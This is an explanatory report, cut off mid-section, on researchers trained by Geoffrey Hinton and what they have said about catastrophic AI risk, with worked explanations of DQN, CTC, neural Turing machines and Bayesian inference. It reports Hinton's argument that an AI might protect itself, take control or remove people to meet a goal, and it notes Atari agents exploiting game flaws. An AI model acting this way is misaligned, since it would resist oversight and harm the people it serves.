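# Hinton-trained AI researchers who have said little in public about AI risk

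## Who did Geoffrey Hinton train, and what counts as a public stance on AI risk?

Geoffrey Hinton, born in London in 1947, is a British and Canadian computer scientist whose work on artificial neural networks underlies most of today's AI. In a neural network, many simple units pass numbers to one another, and the network learns by changing the strengths of the connections between them. In the 1980s Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams worked on backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in a network's output to find how much each connection contributed to it. Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon University to the University of Toronto in 1987. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he moved partly because the US Department of Defense was funding AI research and he thought AI had no place in combat. In 2012 he and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and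 Ilya Sutskever, built the image-recognition network AlexNet. Google bought the three researchers' company in 2013, and Hinton worked half-time for Google until 2023. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he has warned about them ever since. Researchers he trained who have said far less about these dangers include Volodymyr Mnih, Alex Graves, Zoubin Ghahramani, Jimmy Ba and Ruslan Salakhutdinov.

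### Hinton's present estimate

Hinton's usual estimate is that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within the next few decades. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) repeated this figure in October 2026 when reporting Hinton's quarrel with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had called the number "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. His answer explains why a 10% risk would matter but not where the 10% comes from, which was Huang's complaint.

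Hinton said on the BBC programme *Newsnight* in September 2026 that 10% was a not unreasonable estimate, but that nobody really knows how to make one, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He was firmer about timing, saying that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be ten years away or less.

Hinton said on *Newsnight* that putting the chance at only 1% would be silly. Six weeks later Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him in a headline as saying "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". He may have had a narrower event or a shorter period in mind, but that is a guess. It seems fairest to treat the 1% figure as an outlier and take his estimate as around 10% or a bit above, loosely held.

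Hinton's argument for the number is that a capable system with a goal will set itself intermediate goals, which he calls subgoals, and some of these may be bad for people. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, retells Hinton's example of an AI told to cut carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI concludes that the best method is to get rid of people, while a much smarter one realises that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. Greater intelligence helps in that example, but Hinton doubts that it is enough. He argues that a system also has reason to protect itself until the job is done, and that one far smarter than humans may take control because control helps it get things done. He also includes deliberate misuse, naming Vladimir Putin as someone who might give an AI a bad goal on purpose.

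Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models, but he does not advocate stopping AI development. He compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. A former student could reject any one of his probability estimate, subgoal argument, time frame and policy views, and still accept the others.

### The roster

A "Hinton-trained" researcher was a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher (postdoc) under Hinton. A postdoc has a doctorate, usually from elsewhere, and spends a few years in a senior scientist's group before finding a permanent post. The table lists the better-known names in rough chronological order. For doctoral students, the date is the year they finished.

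| Researcher | Tie to Hinton | Date | Thesis subject or shared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Brown | Doctoral student | 1987 | Speech recognition |
| Yann LeCun | Postdoc | 1987–1988 | A joint book review |
| Radford Neal | Doctoral student | 1994 | Bayesian learning in neural networks |
| Richard Zemel | Doctoral student | 1994 | Learning without labelled examples |
| Peter Dayan | Postdoc | Joint papers from 1995 | Helmholtz machines, an early generative network |
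| **Zoubin Ghahramani** | Postdoc | Joint reports from 1996 | Statistical models of data that change over time |
| Carl Rasmussen | Doctoral student | 1996 | Gaussian processes, a method of prediction |
| Brendan Frey | Doctoral student | 1997 | Bayesian networks for classification and compression |
| Yee Whye Teh | Doctoral student | 2003 | Approximations for graphical models |
| **Ruslan Salakhutdinov** | Doctoral student | 2009 | Deep generative models |
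| Marc'Aurelio Ranzato | Postdoc | From 2009 | Models of natural images |
| Ilya Sutskever | Doctoral student | 2012 | Recurrent neural networks |
| **Alex Graves** | Postdoc | Joint paper in 2013 | Speech recognition with recurrent networks |
| **Volodymyr Mnih** | Doctoral student | 2013 | Labelling aerial images |
| George Dahl | Doctoral student | 2015 | Deep learning for speech, chemistry and language |
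| **Jimmy Ba** | Doctoral student | 2018 | Attention in neural networks |

Hinton's doctoral students are well documented. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) gives the year and title of every completed doctorate, though it puts the total at 37 and lists 39 names. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton's former PhD students* has 38 of the same names and omits Ba because it stops at 2016. There are other small discrepancies. For example, both lists date Zemel's doctorate to 1994, while the University of Toronto's *Six degrees of separation*, a 2017 news feature, gives 1993. The one-year difference does not affect this report.

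Postdocs are harder to count because Hinton lists none in his CV and the evidence is scattered. An undated University of Toronto page, *Neural Network Research Group*, lists Ghahramani as the group's only postdoctoral fellow at the time and includes Dayan and LeCun among the former members. Academic Tree's *University of Toronto*, part of an online genealogy of researchers, lists both Ghahramani and LeCun as Hinton's postdocs. Ranzato described himself as a postdoctoral fellow working in Hinton's lab since July 2009. It is debatable whether Iain Murray counts as Hinton's postdoc, because he held a Toronto fellowship with the support of Hinton, Neal and Sam Roweis.

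Journalists often call people with looser ties to Hinton his students, too. The University of Toronto's *From AI to Atari* collects the memories of three of them. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, began working with Hinton as an undergraduate, became his first employee at Google Brain, and has neither a master's degree nor a doctorate. Chris Maddison also started with him as an undergraduate, in 2011. Kevin Swersky worked with him as a graduate student but is not on Hinton's list of doctorates. Krizhevsky's absence from that list is stranger, because the group's most famous network is named after him.

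### How the five fit in

Three of the five took their doctorates under Hinton.

Salakhutdinov published a paper with Hinton in *Science* in 2006 on using neural networks to compress data, and finished his doctorate in 2009. He later joined the Toronto faculty, co-advised two of Hinton's last doctoral students, and shared a million-dollar Google research grant with Hinton in 2013. By 2017 he was directing AI research at Apple and held a post at Carnegie Mellon.

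Mnih, whom Hinton lists as Vlad, finished in 2013 and went to DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. (Andriy Mnih, who finished in 2009, is a different student.) Hinton sat on DeepMind's advisory board from 2012 to 2014, and he and Vlad Mnih wrote a paper together in 2016, with Ba as first author.

Ba was the last of these students. An undated University of Toronto page lists only two current graduate students of Hinton's, Ba and Cem Anil. By the time Ba finished in 2018, Hinton had been an emeritus professor for four years and was spending half his time at Google. Ba and Hinton kept publishing together in 2019, and Ba later helped found xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

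Graves and Ghahramani already had doctorates from elsewhere when they came to work with Hinton. Graves had trained in Switzerland and Germany under Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks. His best-documented link to Hinton is a 2013 paper on speech recognition that the two wrote with Abdel-rahman Mohamed, one of Hinton's doctoral students. Like Mnih, Graves went on to DeepMind. Ghahramani came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and wrote several reports and papers with Hinton between 1996 and 2000. He later became a professor at Cambridge and then a research leader at Google.

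This group is small, with three of Hinton's 39 doctoral students and two of his postdocs, whose total number nobody has properly counted. Because these five were chosen for having said little in public about AI risk, we can't yet conclude anything from them about the other 36 doctoral students.

All five had left Hinton's supervision at least five years before he resigned from Google. He taught them how to make neural networks work. Alpañés recalls that when people asked Hinton in those days why he worked on AI, he would answer with a line from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer about going ahead with whatever is "technically sweet". His students may have known his views on military money, but there is no particular reason to think they picked up a fear of extinction from him, since he was not yet voicing it in public. If they disagree with him about AI risk, they are disagreeing largely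 with views that emerged in 2023.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

People use "AI risk" to mean anything from biased hiring software to human extinction. Because a researcher can say a lot about one end of that range and nothing about the other, it helps to use two narrower terms.

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI harms a large share of humanity, through misuse or through loss of human control. *Existential risk* is the chance of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently remove its control over its future. If a terrorist group used AI to design a virus that killed a quarter of the world's people, and the survivors rebuilt, that would be catastrophic but not existential. If AI systems permanently took over every important decision without killing anyone, that would be existential on this definition. Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate is for AI wiping out humanity, which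 is an existential risk.

A *public stance* is a view on catastrophic risk from AI that a person has put on record, whether worried, unworried or undecided. Saying "I have thought about this and I don't know" counts as a stance, but discussing only fairness, privacy or jobs does not, even at length. *Silence* means that the sources searched contain no public stance, though one may exist elsewhere.

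Some remarks fall just short of a public stance. Frosst, looking back on his years with Hinton, said he appreciated how thoughtfully Hinton considers the possible bad consequences of the technology. That is praise for a teacher, and it would be a stretch to infer any view on catastrophic risk from it.

### Four kinds of record

The evidence about a researcher's view falls into four grades, based on how much it reveals about that view, regardless of how worried the researcher is. A flat dismissal of AI risk in someone's own words is better evidence than an ambiguous sign of concern.

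A *direct statement*, in which the person speaks or writes about catastrophic risk in their own words, is the best evidence. It is the only kind that can be expected to include a probability, a time frame, a mechanism and the person's own doubts. Hinton's interviews are an example, though the stray 1% shows that even a direct quotation needs its context. Joint articles are slightly weaker evidence, because each author may not endorse every sentence. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Hinton co-wrote in *Science* in 2024, has 25 authors.

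The next kind of stance is a *signature* on a text that somebody else drafted. The best-known is the 2023 extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, which says in one sentence that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. A signer has accepted that the risk deserves serious attention but has given no number and no reasons. How much a signature reveals also depends heavily on the wording. In October 2026 Hinton, his fellow neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other scientists signed an open letter about AI models with hacking abilities. As Constantin reports, they want a global organisation to decide how securely developers must confine such models and to keep a log of escapes. Someone could sign that letter because they worry about ordinary cybercrime, without considering extinction.

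*Safety research or a safety role* is even weaker evidence of a stance. A person who spends years on keeping AI systems under human control probably thinks the problem is real. But people also take jobs because the work is interesting or because a manager assigned it, and "safety" covers a wide range of work, including stopping a chatbot from being rude. A safety role is therefore informative only if we know what the work was.

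The last category is *nothing found*, which describes the search at least as much as the person. Researchers speak in seminars, on panels and on podcasts that nobody transcribes, and they delete old posts. The right wording is therefore "no statement was found", not "he has said nothing".

### Three ways of having little public stance

The five researchers have all said little in public about AI risk, but their records differ, and treating them alike would be unfair to at least two of them.

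For some researchers, a search finds no stated view on catastrophic risk. Mnih, Graves and Ghahramani may be among them, depending on whether anything they have said about AI in general is close enough to the subject to count as a stance.

Ba's case is different because he has made a public forecast about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. Many people fear a loss of control because they expect this kind of acceleration, but an enthusiast could make the same forecast. Such a forecast is a claim about the pace of AI, and counts as a stance on risk only if the forecaster also says whether the result would be dangerous.

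Salakhutdinov has openly disagreed with Hinton about the danger of AI. By the definition above, that is as much a public stance as Hinton's own, though it has drawn little attention.

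## What did Mnih, Graves and Ghahramani build, and what have they said about AI risk?

Mnih and Graves wrote a 2013 DeepMind paper with five colleagues about a program that learned to play video games from the images on the screen. Ghahramani, who was a vice-president at Google DeepMind by 2023, is better known for research on how machines should handle uncertainty. The work of all three is much better documented than their views on catastrophic risk, although Ghahramani came close to the subject in evidence to the British Parliament.

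### Mnih and the deep Q-network

In *reinforcement learning*, a program (the *agent*) takes actions, receives rewards and learns which actions bring more reward. In a video game, the reward is the change in the score. Before 2013, most successful systems relied on features that people had chosen by hand, such as the position of a ball. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues built an agent that learned without such features. It received only the screen image, the reward, a signal when the game ended and a list of possible actions.

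"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives three reasons why it was hard to train a neural network to play video games. An image-recognition network learns from a large set of pictures that people have labelled, whereas a network learning a game gets only a reward, a single number that is often zero and may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. Standard training methods also assume that examples are independent, but each screen in a game looks almost the same as the one before. Finally, the examples change as the network improves, because a better player reaches parts of the game that a beginner never sees.

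Two decades earlier, a program called TD-Gammon had learned to play backgammon at a superhuman level, using a small neural network and playing against itself. Attempts to use the same approach in chess, Go and checkers did less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Others found that combining a neural network with *Q-learning*, the method that DQN uses, could make the network's estimates grow without limit. Most of the field turned to simpler models with better mathematical guarantees.

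The *deep Q-network* (DQN) is named after Q(s, a), the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a point now, and a point a hundred steps away is worth almost nothing, so games with long delays need a γ much closer to 1. An agent that knew the true Q values would only have to pick the action with the highest one, so an agent can learn to play by estimating Q.

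The 2013 program repeats this cycle millions of times:

1. It converts the 210 × 160 colour screen to grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 × 84 pixels. It then stacks the last four screens together, since a single still picture does not show which way a ball is moving.
2. It feeds the pixels into a convolutional network, a type of network that scans an image for local patterns. The last layer has one output for each possible action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game. One pass through the network therefore gives an estimated Q value for every action.
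3. It usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes takes a random one in order to explore. At the start of training every action is random. Over the first million frames the share of random actions falls to 10%.
4. It stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a *replay memory*, which holds the most recent million frames.
5. It draws 32 of these stored experiences at random, calculates a target value for each, and adjusts the network's weights so that its estimates move towards the targets.

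The target in the last step is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it has landed in, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available there. If the game has ended, the target is just r.

Suppose the agent hits a brick and gets a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the network estimates that the best action in the next situation is worth 2. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the network had estimated 2.0 for the action the agent took, that was 0.8 too low. Training uses backpropagation to find which way to change the weights, then changes them slightly to reduce the square of this gap, here 0.64. The new estimate might be 2.05 rather than 2.8. The network uses the same weights for every screen, so its estimates for similar screens change too.

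The network learns partly from its own guesses, since the 2 in this example is an estimate, but the reward of 1 is real, so each update adds a little real information to the estimates. The situation just before a point is scored gets a high value first, then the situation before that one, and so on backwards. After enough updates, the network can assign a high value to a move whose reward comes many steps later.

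The replay memory deals with near-identical examples by drawing old experiences at random, which breaks up the sequence and lets the program learn from each experience more than once. It also guards against a feedback loop that Mnih and his co-authors describe. If moving left looks best, the program stays on the left of the screen and learns only about the left. If its estimates then favor moving right, its new examples all come from the right. Mixing experiences from many past periods smooths out these swings.

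A second kind of instability arises because updating the network also changes the target. Suppose an update in the example raises the estimate for the chosen action from 2.0 to 2.4. The next screen looks nearly the same, so the update also raises the best next value from 2 to 2.5. The target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, and the gap grows from 0.8 to 0.85 even though the estimate moved in the right direction. The 2015 version of DQN therefore has a second copy of the network, the *target network*, which only supplies the next-situation values. Its weights stay fixed for thousands of updates, so the target stays at 2.8 while the main network's estimate moves toward it. The program then copies the main network's weights into the target network and repeats the process.

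### How well DQN played

In 2013 DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games the team tried, and beat an expert human player on three. The better-known results came two years later, in a *Nature* paper with Mnih as first author. In *From Pixels to Actions*, a summary for a general audience, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report that DQN played 49 games with the same network design and settings and outperformed previous machine-learning methods on 43. On more than half of the games, it performed at over 75% of the level of a professional human games tester.

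The researchers calculated that percentage by setting random play at 0% and the professional tester at 100%, rather than by dividing DQN's score by the tester's. If random play earned 100 points in a game and the tester earned 1,100, a DQN score of 900 would count as 80%. This scale is sensible because a program that presses buttons at random should get no credit, but it means that "human level" refers to one tester's performance.

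Kumaran and Hassabis also report that DQN did much worse with its replay memory switched off. They describe how DQN learned to play Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. It learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind. Nobody had programmed this strategy; DQN learned it because the estimated value of the later points had spread back to the digging.

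DQN's learning method was general, but the team trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well. A few Atari games remained difficult for years. By 2020 researchers had succeeded on a set of 57 games, using an extra controller to manage how the agent learned in each one.

### Graves, from speech to proteins

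Graves co-wrote the 2013 Atari paper, but most of his own inventions deal with sequences such as speech and handwriting. Fast Foundation's *Dr. Alex Graves*, a speaker biography from his time at DeepMind, says that he studied theoretical physics at Edinburgh and mathematics at Cambridge before his doctorate, and that he did postdocs in Munich and with Hinton. The biography credits him with a method called connectionist temporal classification and with the neural Turing machine.

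*Connectionist temporal classification* (CTC) solves the problem of aligning a recording with its transcript. A recording of the word "cat" might consist of 50 short slices, while the transcript has three letters. The obvious way to train a network would require someone to mark which slices belong to which letter. That is slow, and it is somewhat arbitrary because one sound runs into the next.

CTC makes the marking unnecessary by adding a "blank" symbol (written "–") to the alphabet. For every slice, the network outputs a probability for each letter and for the blank. Choosing one symbol per slice gives a *path*. CTC turns a path into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks, so "c c – a – t t" becomes "cat". The blank also allows double letters, because "l – l" becomes "ll" while "l l" becomes a single "l".

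Many paths produce the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities. For example, suppose a recording has two slices and the alphabet has only the letter "a". The network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first slice and 0.5 in the second, with the rest going to the blank.

| First slice | Second slice | Probability | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | a |
| a | blank | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | a |
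| blank | a | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | a |
| blank | blank | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | (nothing) |

The text "a" has a total probability of 0.8. If "a" is the correct transcript, training pushes that total towards 1 without specifying where the network should place the letter in the recording. A real recording has too many paths to list, but a program can calculate the total by working through the slices in order and combining paths that have reached the same point in the transcript.

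According to *Alex Graves (computer scientist)*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, a recurrent network trained with CTC won several handwriting-recognition competitions in 2009. Recurrent networks carry information forward from each step to the next, and this was the first one to win contests in pattern recognition. Google later used CTC-trained recurrent networks for speech recognition on smartphones.

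The *neural Turing machine* addresses a weakness of ordinary recurrent networks, which have to hold everything they remember in the same small set of numbers that they compute with. Graves and his colleagues gave the network a separate memory, a table with rows M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each of which is a list of numbers. The network reads from the memory by giving each row a weight and taking the weighted sum:

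r = Σ wᵢMᵢ

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If the memory holds the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 2), and the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the network reads 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (4, 2) = (1.1, 0.4). This is mostly the first row, with some of the other two mixed in.

An ordinary computer reads exactly one row at a time, but doing the same here would make training much harder. Backpropagation calculates how a slight change in each connection would alter the error, and a switch from reading row 1 to reading row 2 can't be made gradually. With a weighted sum, the network can shift a little weight from one row to another and the result changes smoothly, so it can learn which rows are worth reading. If it needs an exact lookup, it can learn to put nearly all the weight on one row. It writes to the memory in the same graded way. The attention mechanism in today's language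 models also reads by taking a weighted sum, but over the text the model has processed rather than a memory table that it writes to.

Graves later left DeepMind and became a staff research scientist at the AI company InstaDeep. His main project of recent years is a way of generating data called *Bayesian flow networks*, which he introduced with three co-authors in 2023. In *Advancing AI with Bayesian Flow Networks*, Graves (2025) traces the idea to 2010, when he was working with autoregressive models. These produce one item at a time in a fixed order, as most language models do with words. It struck him as unnatural that such a model goes from having no information about an item to having all of it in a single step, whereas people usually gather information gradually.

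He explains the alternative with two characters, Alice, who knows the true data, such as a picture, and Bob, who is trying to work it out. Alice sends a series of noisy messages, vague at first and then sharper. Bob updates his beliefs after each one using Bayes' rule, which combines his earlier beliefs with how well the new message fits. Suppose Bob guesses that the brightness of one pixel is 0, with a precision (a measure of confidence) of 1, and Alice sends the value 0.8 with a precision of 3. Bob's new guess is the average of the two, weighted by precision, which is (1 × 0 + 3 × 0.8) ÷ 4 = 0.6, and its precision is 4. If a sharper message then arrives with the value 0.7 and a precision of 12, his guess moves to (4 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.7) ÷ 16 = 0.675.

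Bayes' rule treats each pixel separately here, so a neural network supplies the relationships between pixels. The network takes all of Bob's current beliefs as input and predicts the data, so that a likely ear in one place makes an eye more likely in another. Training improves these predictions until the messages Bob expects are close to the ones Alice sends. To generate a new picture, the program leaves Alice out and uses the network's predictions in place of the true data.

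This resembles *diffusion*, the method behind many image generators, in which a network learns to reverse a process that gradually corrupts a picture with noise. Graves acknowledges that the final equations sometimes look alike, but says he developed his approach independently and wasn't paying attention to diffusion models, which date from 2015, until 2020. He thinks his version has an advantage for data made of separate symbols, such as text. Although a letter can't be halfway between A and B, Bob's confidence that it is an A can move smoothly from 50% to 90%. Graves claims only that Bayesian flow networks perform on a par with existing approaches and sometimes need fewer steps.

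Proteins are also strings of symbols, and much of the follow-up work has been in biology. Graves mentions models for protein sequences, antibodies and three-dimensional molecules. He and nine co-authors published a paper on the protein model in *Nature Communications*, and InstaDeep lists the paper among the publications in *Decision-Making AI For The Enterprise*.

### Are Mnih and Graves silent about catastrophic risk?

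DQN is relevant to Hinton's argument about subgoals because it maximises a reward and finds its own intermediate steps. The tunnel in Breakout is a harmless example of such a step. The 2013 Atari paper also contains two observations that people who work on AI safety would recognise.

Scores vary enormously between Atari games, so during training Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. This made it easier to use the same settings for every game, but they acknowledge that it also meant the agent could not tell a large reward from a small one. They had trained it to score often, which isn't quite the same as scoring highly. They also note that an earlier Atari program from a different group, which practised on identical repeats of the same game, learned to exploit design flaws in several games. Many researchers now worry that far more capable systems could pursue a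 slightly wrong target or exploit loopholes.

The first passage explains a choice about training, and the second describes how a rival method got its results. Both show that Mnih and Graves had seen small versions of these problems by 2013. Neither passage shows what the two researchers thought of the problems, so neither is evidence of a concern about safety.

In his 2025 article, Graves hopes that Bayesian flow networks will spread to new fields, and he does not mention misuse, loss of control or regulation. But few people would discuss extinction in a company's introduction to a new method or in a paper about Atari games. The two men's technical work leaves their views on catastrophic risk unknown, and it would be unfair to call either of them silent without checking his interviews, talks and social media posts.

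### Ghahramani's case for machines that know how uncertain they are

Graves uses Bayes' rule as one component in his method, while Ghahramani treats it as closer to a general theory of learning. In his *Nature* review article "Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence", Ghahramani (2015) argues that many aspects of intelligence depend on representing uncertainty carefully. On this view, a machine learns from data by working out which models of the world could plausibly have produced that data. There are nearly always several, and the machine should keep track of all of them, with a probability for each, instead of committing to the best one.

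He distinguishes several levels of uncertainty. Measurements contain noise, such as blur in an image. The numbers inside a model may be wrong, or the model may be the wrong type, as when someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Probability theory can express all of these in the same terms. The machine starts with a *prior*, its probabilities before seeing the data, and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a *posterior*, its probabilities afterwards.

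Ghahramani gives an example from medicine. A rare disease affects about 11 people in a million. A certain symptom appears in 80% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it. A patient with the symptom has only about a 0.09% chance of having the disease, though it is easy to assume the chance is high. In a million people, roughly 9 of the 11 with the disease will have the symptom, along with about 10,000 people who don't have the disease.

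A genetic marker linked to the disease is similarly weak evidence alone, giving a probability of about 0.08%. If the patient has both the marker and the symptom, the probability rises to 6%, which is high enough to justify more tests but far too low to justify dangerous treatment. A machine that reported only the most likely answer would say "no disease" in all three cases, so the doctor would not know when more tests were justified.

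He also offers a more theoretical argument, the *Dutch book*. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and also a 60% chance of no rain. They should then be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs £1.20 and returns £1 whatever the weather. Anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be offered a set of bets like this that is sure to lose money, and the same is true of a machine that acts on its estimates.

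Ghahramani acknowledges that the main objection to this approach is practical. Considering every possible model means adding up so many possibilities that researchers usually have to approximate. He also concedes that neural networks were doing very well at recognising speech and images without explicitly representing uncertainty about their own structure or weights. He was more interested in problems where a decision depends on how uncertain the answer is.

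Ghahramani argues that uncertainty still matters with large data sets because many of them are collections of small ones. A hospital may have records for a million patients but very little information about any one of them, so predictions about individual patients remain uncertain.

One passage in the review bears on self-improving AI. *Bayesian optimisation* is a way of finding the best setting for something, such as the dose of a drug, when each test takes a lot of time or money. A program keeps a probability distribution over the possible results and uses it to choose the next experiment. Researchers had started to use this to tune the training of neural networks, which Ghahramani describes as an example of "the application of machine intelligence to improve machine intelligence". He presents it as a useful tool and doesn't predict that the process will become self-reinforcing or mention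 any danger, so the passage isn't a public stance on catastrophic risk.

### Why uncertainty matters for reliability

Ghahramani's approach lets people know when not to trust a machine. In *Enhancing the reliability of artificial intelligence* (2016), a University of Cambridge article published a few months after the first death of a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, he said of machines that "when they are unsure, we want them to tell us." He complained that people don't really know what is going on inside machine-learning systems, and suggested adding a step in which the machine tests its own certainty. This goal is usually called *calibration*. If a calibrated system assigns 70% confidence to many answers, about 70% of them are right.

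Ghahramani's group had already built a tool along these lines, the Automatic Statistician. Given a set of measurements over time, it searches for patterns and writes a report of 5 to 15 pages in plain English. It also checks the model it has chosen against the data. One of the sample reports in the *Nature* review includes a warning about statistically significant discrepancies between the data and part of the model.

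His Cambridge colleague Adrian Weller gave the example of a car whose system detects that conditions have changed, perhaps because of fog and heavy traffic. It could then raise an alert and hand control to a human driver. This is difficult because a system's confidence depends on its assumptions, which may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, so it can be confident when it should be uncertain.

All of this concerns reliability and bears only indirectly on catastrophic risk. A powerful AI that was unsure whether people wanted what it was about to do might stop and ask, which would be a safeguard. But Ghahramani's examples concern uncertainty about facts, such as whether a patient is ill. In Hinton's example of an AI that cuts carbon dioxide by getting rid of people, the problem is the AI's goal, and the AI could have that goal while being perfectly calibrated about how far emissions would fall.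 Someone could therefore spend a career on calibration whether they thought Hinton was right or badly wrong.

### Ghahramani's posts and the Leverhulme Centre

Ghahramani has moved between universities and companies more than Mnih or Graves. A host introducing his 2017 lecture at the University of Oxford described him as a student of Michael Jordan, a leading figure in statistical machine learning. He later became Professor of Information Engineering at Cambridge and the university's first director at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for research on data and AI. According to a 2025 speaker biography from MIT Technology Review, he co-founded Geometric Intelligence, which became Uber's AI laboratory. He was then Uber's chief scientist and vice-president for AI before moving to Google. The biography lists his current posts as vice-president of research at Google DeepMind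 and professor at Cambridge.

Ghahramani's role as deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is more relevant to risk. The centre is a Cambridge-led institute that studies the effects of AI on society, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as partners, and it started with a £10 million grant. The philosopher Huw Price was academic director, according to the centre's website. Ghahramani became deputy director when the centre started and kept the role for at least two years, since a 2018 conference biography from O'Reilly lists it alongside his job at Uber.

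When Cambridge announced the Leverhulme Centre in January 2016, Ghahramani said of machine intelligence that "we need to understand where this is all leading" (Cambridge Machine Learning Group, *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre*, 2016). He also wanted to make sure that research "continues to benefit humanity", wording that assumes it was already doing so.

The centre opened in October 2016 with a speech by the physicist Stephen Hawking. Hawking said powerful AI would be "either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity", as reported in The Long and Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016). Ghahramani introduced the speech, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre* (2016), though introducing it doesn't mean he agreed with it.

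The deputy directorship is better evidence of Ghahramani's views than the introduction, but it doesn't show how worried he was. The centre studied the regulation of autonomous weapons and the effect of AI on democracy, as well as the long-term future. A person could help to run it because they feared a catastrophe, or because they thought such fears were exaggerated and wanted better research. The role does show that he publicly supported studying where AI was heading, seven years before Hinton, his former postdoctoral supervisor, resigned from Google.

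### Ghahramani's evidence to the House of Lords

On 21 November 2023, Ghahramani gave evidence to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament, for its inquiry into large language models. Hinton had left Google about six months earlier, and the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park at the start of November.

Some of Ghahramani's evidence was about reliability, according to the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Lord Kamall asked about "hallucination", the tendency of language models to make things up, and whether a model could be trained to say that it didn't know. Jonas Andrulis, head of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, replied that this was possible but "a bit of a hack". Ghahramani said that Google's chatbot Bard helped users check its answers by giving them a button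 to look up a response in ordinary search and by showing several drafts, which sometimes contradicted one another. These features were meant to convey that people should not rely on Bard completely. In 2015 he had described machines that would carry a probability for every belief, but Bard's users had to notice the contradictions themselves.

Baroness Fraser then asked how quickly companies and governments should agree on safety standards. Ghahramani welcomed the summit and said that "there are a lot of present risks and there are also longer-term risks", and that neither should be neglected. He listed bias, misinformation, toxic content and phishing as present risks. He also gave a near-future example, a language model with access to someone's bank account that could book flights and might "go terribly wrong". He gave no examples of longer-term risks.

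The phrase is ambiguous. He may have meant loss of control or human extinction, which had been in the news all year, or something less drastic, such as job losses. "Longer-term" might not even have meant very far off, since Andrulis had just told the committee that the Bletchley discussions looked two or three years ahead. In the remark, he acknowledged that longer-term risks exist and deserve attention, but did not say that AI could harm a large share of humanity. On a strict reading, it therefore falls just short of a public stance on catastrophic risk.

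He was also representing Google DeepMind, and explained at one point that by "we" he meant Google. Readers of the transcript cannot distinguish his own views from the company's.

Ghahramani's views on policy were clearer. He hoped the UK's new AI Safety Institute would start work quickly, and called it "incredibly valuable" to have outside bodies assess the risks of models. He said models had to be tested both before and after release. Hinton also wants independent evaluators to test models, so they agree on at least one remedy. But people who worry only about fraud and misinformation also have good reason to want outside testing, and Ghahramani told the committee not to lose sight of the opportunities.

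Four web searches and one news search found no other statement by Ghahramani about catastrophe. He has given talks for decades, so this was a fairly light search, and a fuller one might find more.

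## What did Jimmy Ba do and say about AI risk at xAI?

Ba went further than Ghahramani by putting a date on self-improving AI. He gave the date in a farewell post on X in February 2026, when he left xAI, the company he had helped Elon Musk found. His influence on the field long predates xAI and comes largely from two techniques he worked on as a graduate student in Toronto.

### Adam and layer normalisation

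For each weight (connection strength) in a neural network, backpropagation computes a *gradient*, the rate at which the error would rise if that weight increased. The simplest training rule, gradient descent, multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight.

The same learning rate has to suit every weight. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight with a gradient of 0.1 moves by 0.0001, while a weight with a gradient of 100 moves by 0.1, a thousand times as far. A learning rate low enough to keep the second weight stable barely moves the first.

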